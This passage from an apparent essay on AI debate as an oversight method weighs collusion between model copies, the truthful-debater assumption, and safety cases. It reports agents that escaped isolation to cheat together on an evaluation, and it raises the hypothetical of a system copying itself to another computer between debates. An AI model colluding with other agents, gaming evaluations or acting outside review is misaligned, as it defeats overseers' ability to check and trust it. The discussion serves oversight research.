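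Keeping the copies apart may not prevent a pact. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) found in *More than Independent* that copies of one model tend to make the same choices without communicating, and that groups mixing two models coordinate less. Keeping copies apart is also difficult. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board and used it to cheat together on their evaluation. Those agents had a common goal, which debaters are not supposed to have, so the incident is evidence about how hard it is to isolate agents, not about how rivals behave.

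Two different models would be less likely to share blind spots or tacitly collude, but they would be less evenly matched. A developer therefore has to give up some independence between the debaters to make them more equal in ability, or the reverse.

### The dispute over a truthful debater

Supporters of debate argue that relying on human judgement makes the second debater necessary. Nobody can express a person's judgement as a polynomial, as the single-prover protocol would require, and with a typical oracle a single prover can't do what two opponents can.

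Yael Tauman Kalai and her co-authors think debate assumes too much. Chen, Kalai and Xi say it assumes that the two models have the right incentives, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. They call the last assumption "particularly concerning". It means assuming that one of the powerful systems is already trustworthy, and Guan and colleagues, who include Kalai, add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI model.

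Irving and colleagues don't need either debater to be honest by nature. Their rules let both debaters choose what to argue for, and even argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. They hope the debaters will be honest because they want to win. Even a completely selfish debater is good enough if exposing the opponent's lie is its best way to win.

The objection still applies in a narrower form. We would have to know that Bob is able to win and that he wants to win more than he wants anything a false verdict could bring him. The score gives him a reason to try to win, but nobody can infer from the rules what a trained model will pursue.

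Kalai and her co-authors avoid this assumption by restricting the questions to robust ones, which excludes questions about a contract that a single bad clause can ruin. Debate could settle such a question with one judgement if the debaters are real opponents. If the developer trusts neither debater, a lawyer would have to read most of the contract to check it.

According to a 2019 argument, we could replace any protocol that uses several AIs with one that uses a single AI. If we can prove that a debate is safe under certain assumptions about people, we could build those assumptions into one AI's beliefs. That AI would know that imitating the debate leads to a good result, and would do something else only if that led to a better one.

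This argument works only if the single AI already wants good results for us. A hostile AI with the same beliefs would understand just as well how the debate would go, but could ignore it. The argument may help someone design a trustworthy adviser, but it doesn't help a verifier facing an untrusted one. The oracle results show that the claim that one untrusted prover can replace two opposing ones is false in general.

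A single rewindable prover can replace several cooperating provers that can't communicate. But rewinding a model doesn't give it a reason to look for flaws in its own argument, so rewinding can't replace an opponent.

### A correct answer and a trustworthy system

Both arguments at the start of this section end with an answer to one question. Even if every premise holds, they don't establish what the system wants or what else it is doing.

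In Shamir's protocol, a friendly prover and a hostile one that both want to prove the same true formula must send the same polynomials, apart from any choice of prime. Because the proof doesn't depend on the prover's motives, the verifier can accept it without trusting the prover, but can't learn those motives from it.

When several answers are correct, the system also chooses which one to give. If Facebook has many groups of 300 users who are all friends with one another, the prover can name any of these groups and the verifier will accept it. Likewise, a proof that a plan meets every item on a checklist doesn't show why the system picked that plan over others that would also pass.

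Debate can cover some of a system's actions as well as its answers, if people ask about them. Irving and colleagues suggest holding a separate debate before each action a robot takes, so that the opponent can warn the judge about the consequences. But this covers only the actions that the system submits for debate. The judge would not review an action the system took between debates, such as copying itself to another computer.

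Developers who want to show that a whole system is safe have borrowed the *safety case* from industries such as aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Correct answers can be only part of such an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to build a safety case from debate. As Holland and colleagues note, inferring honesty from success in debate requires further assumptions about how developers train and deploy the system. The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques".
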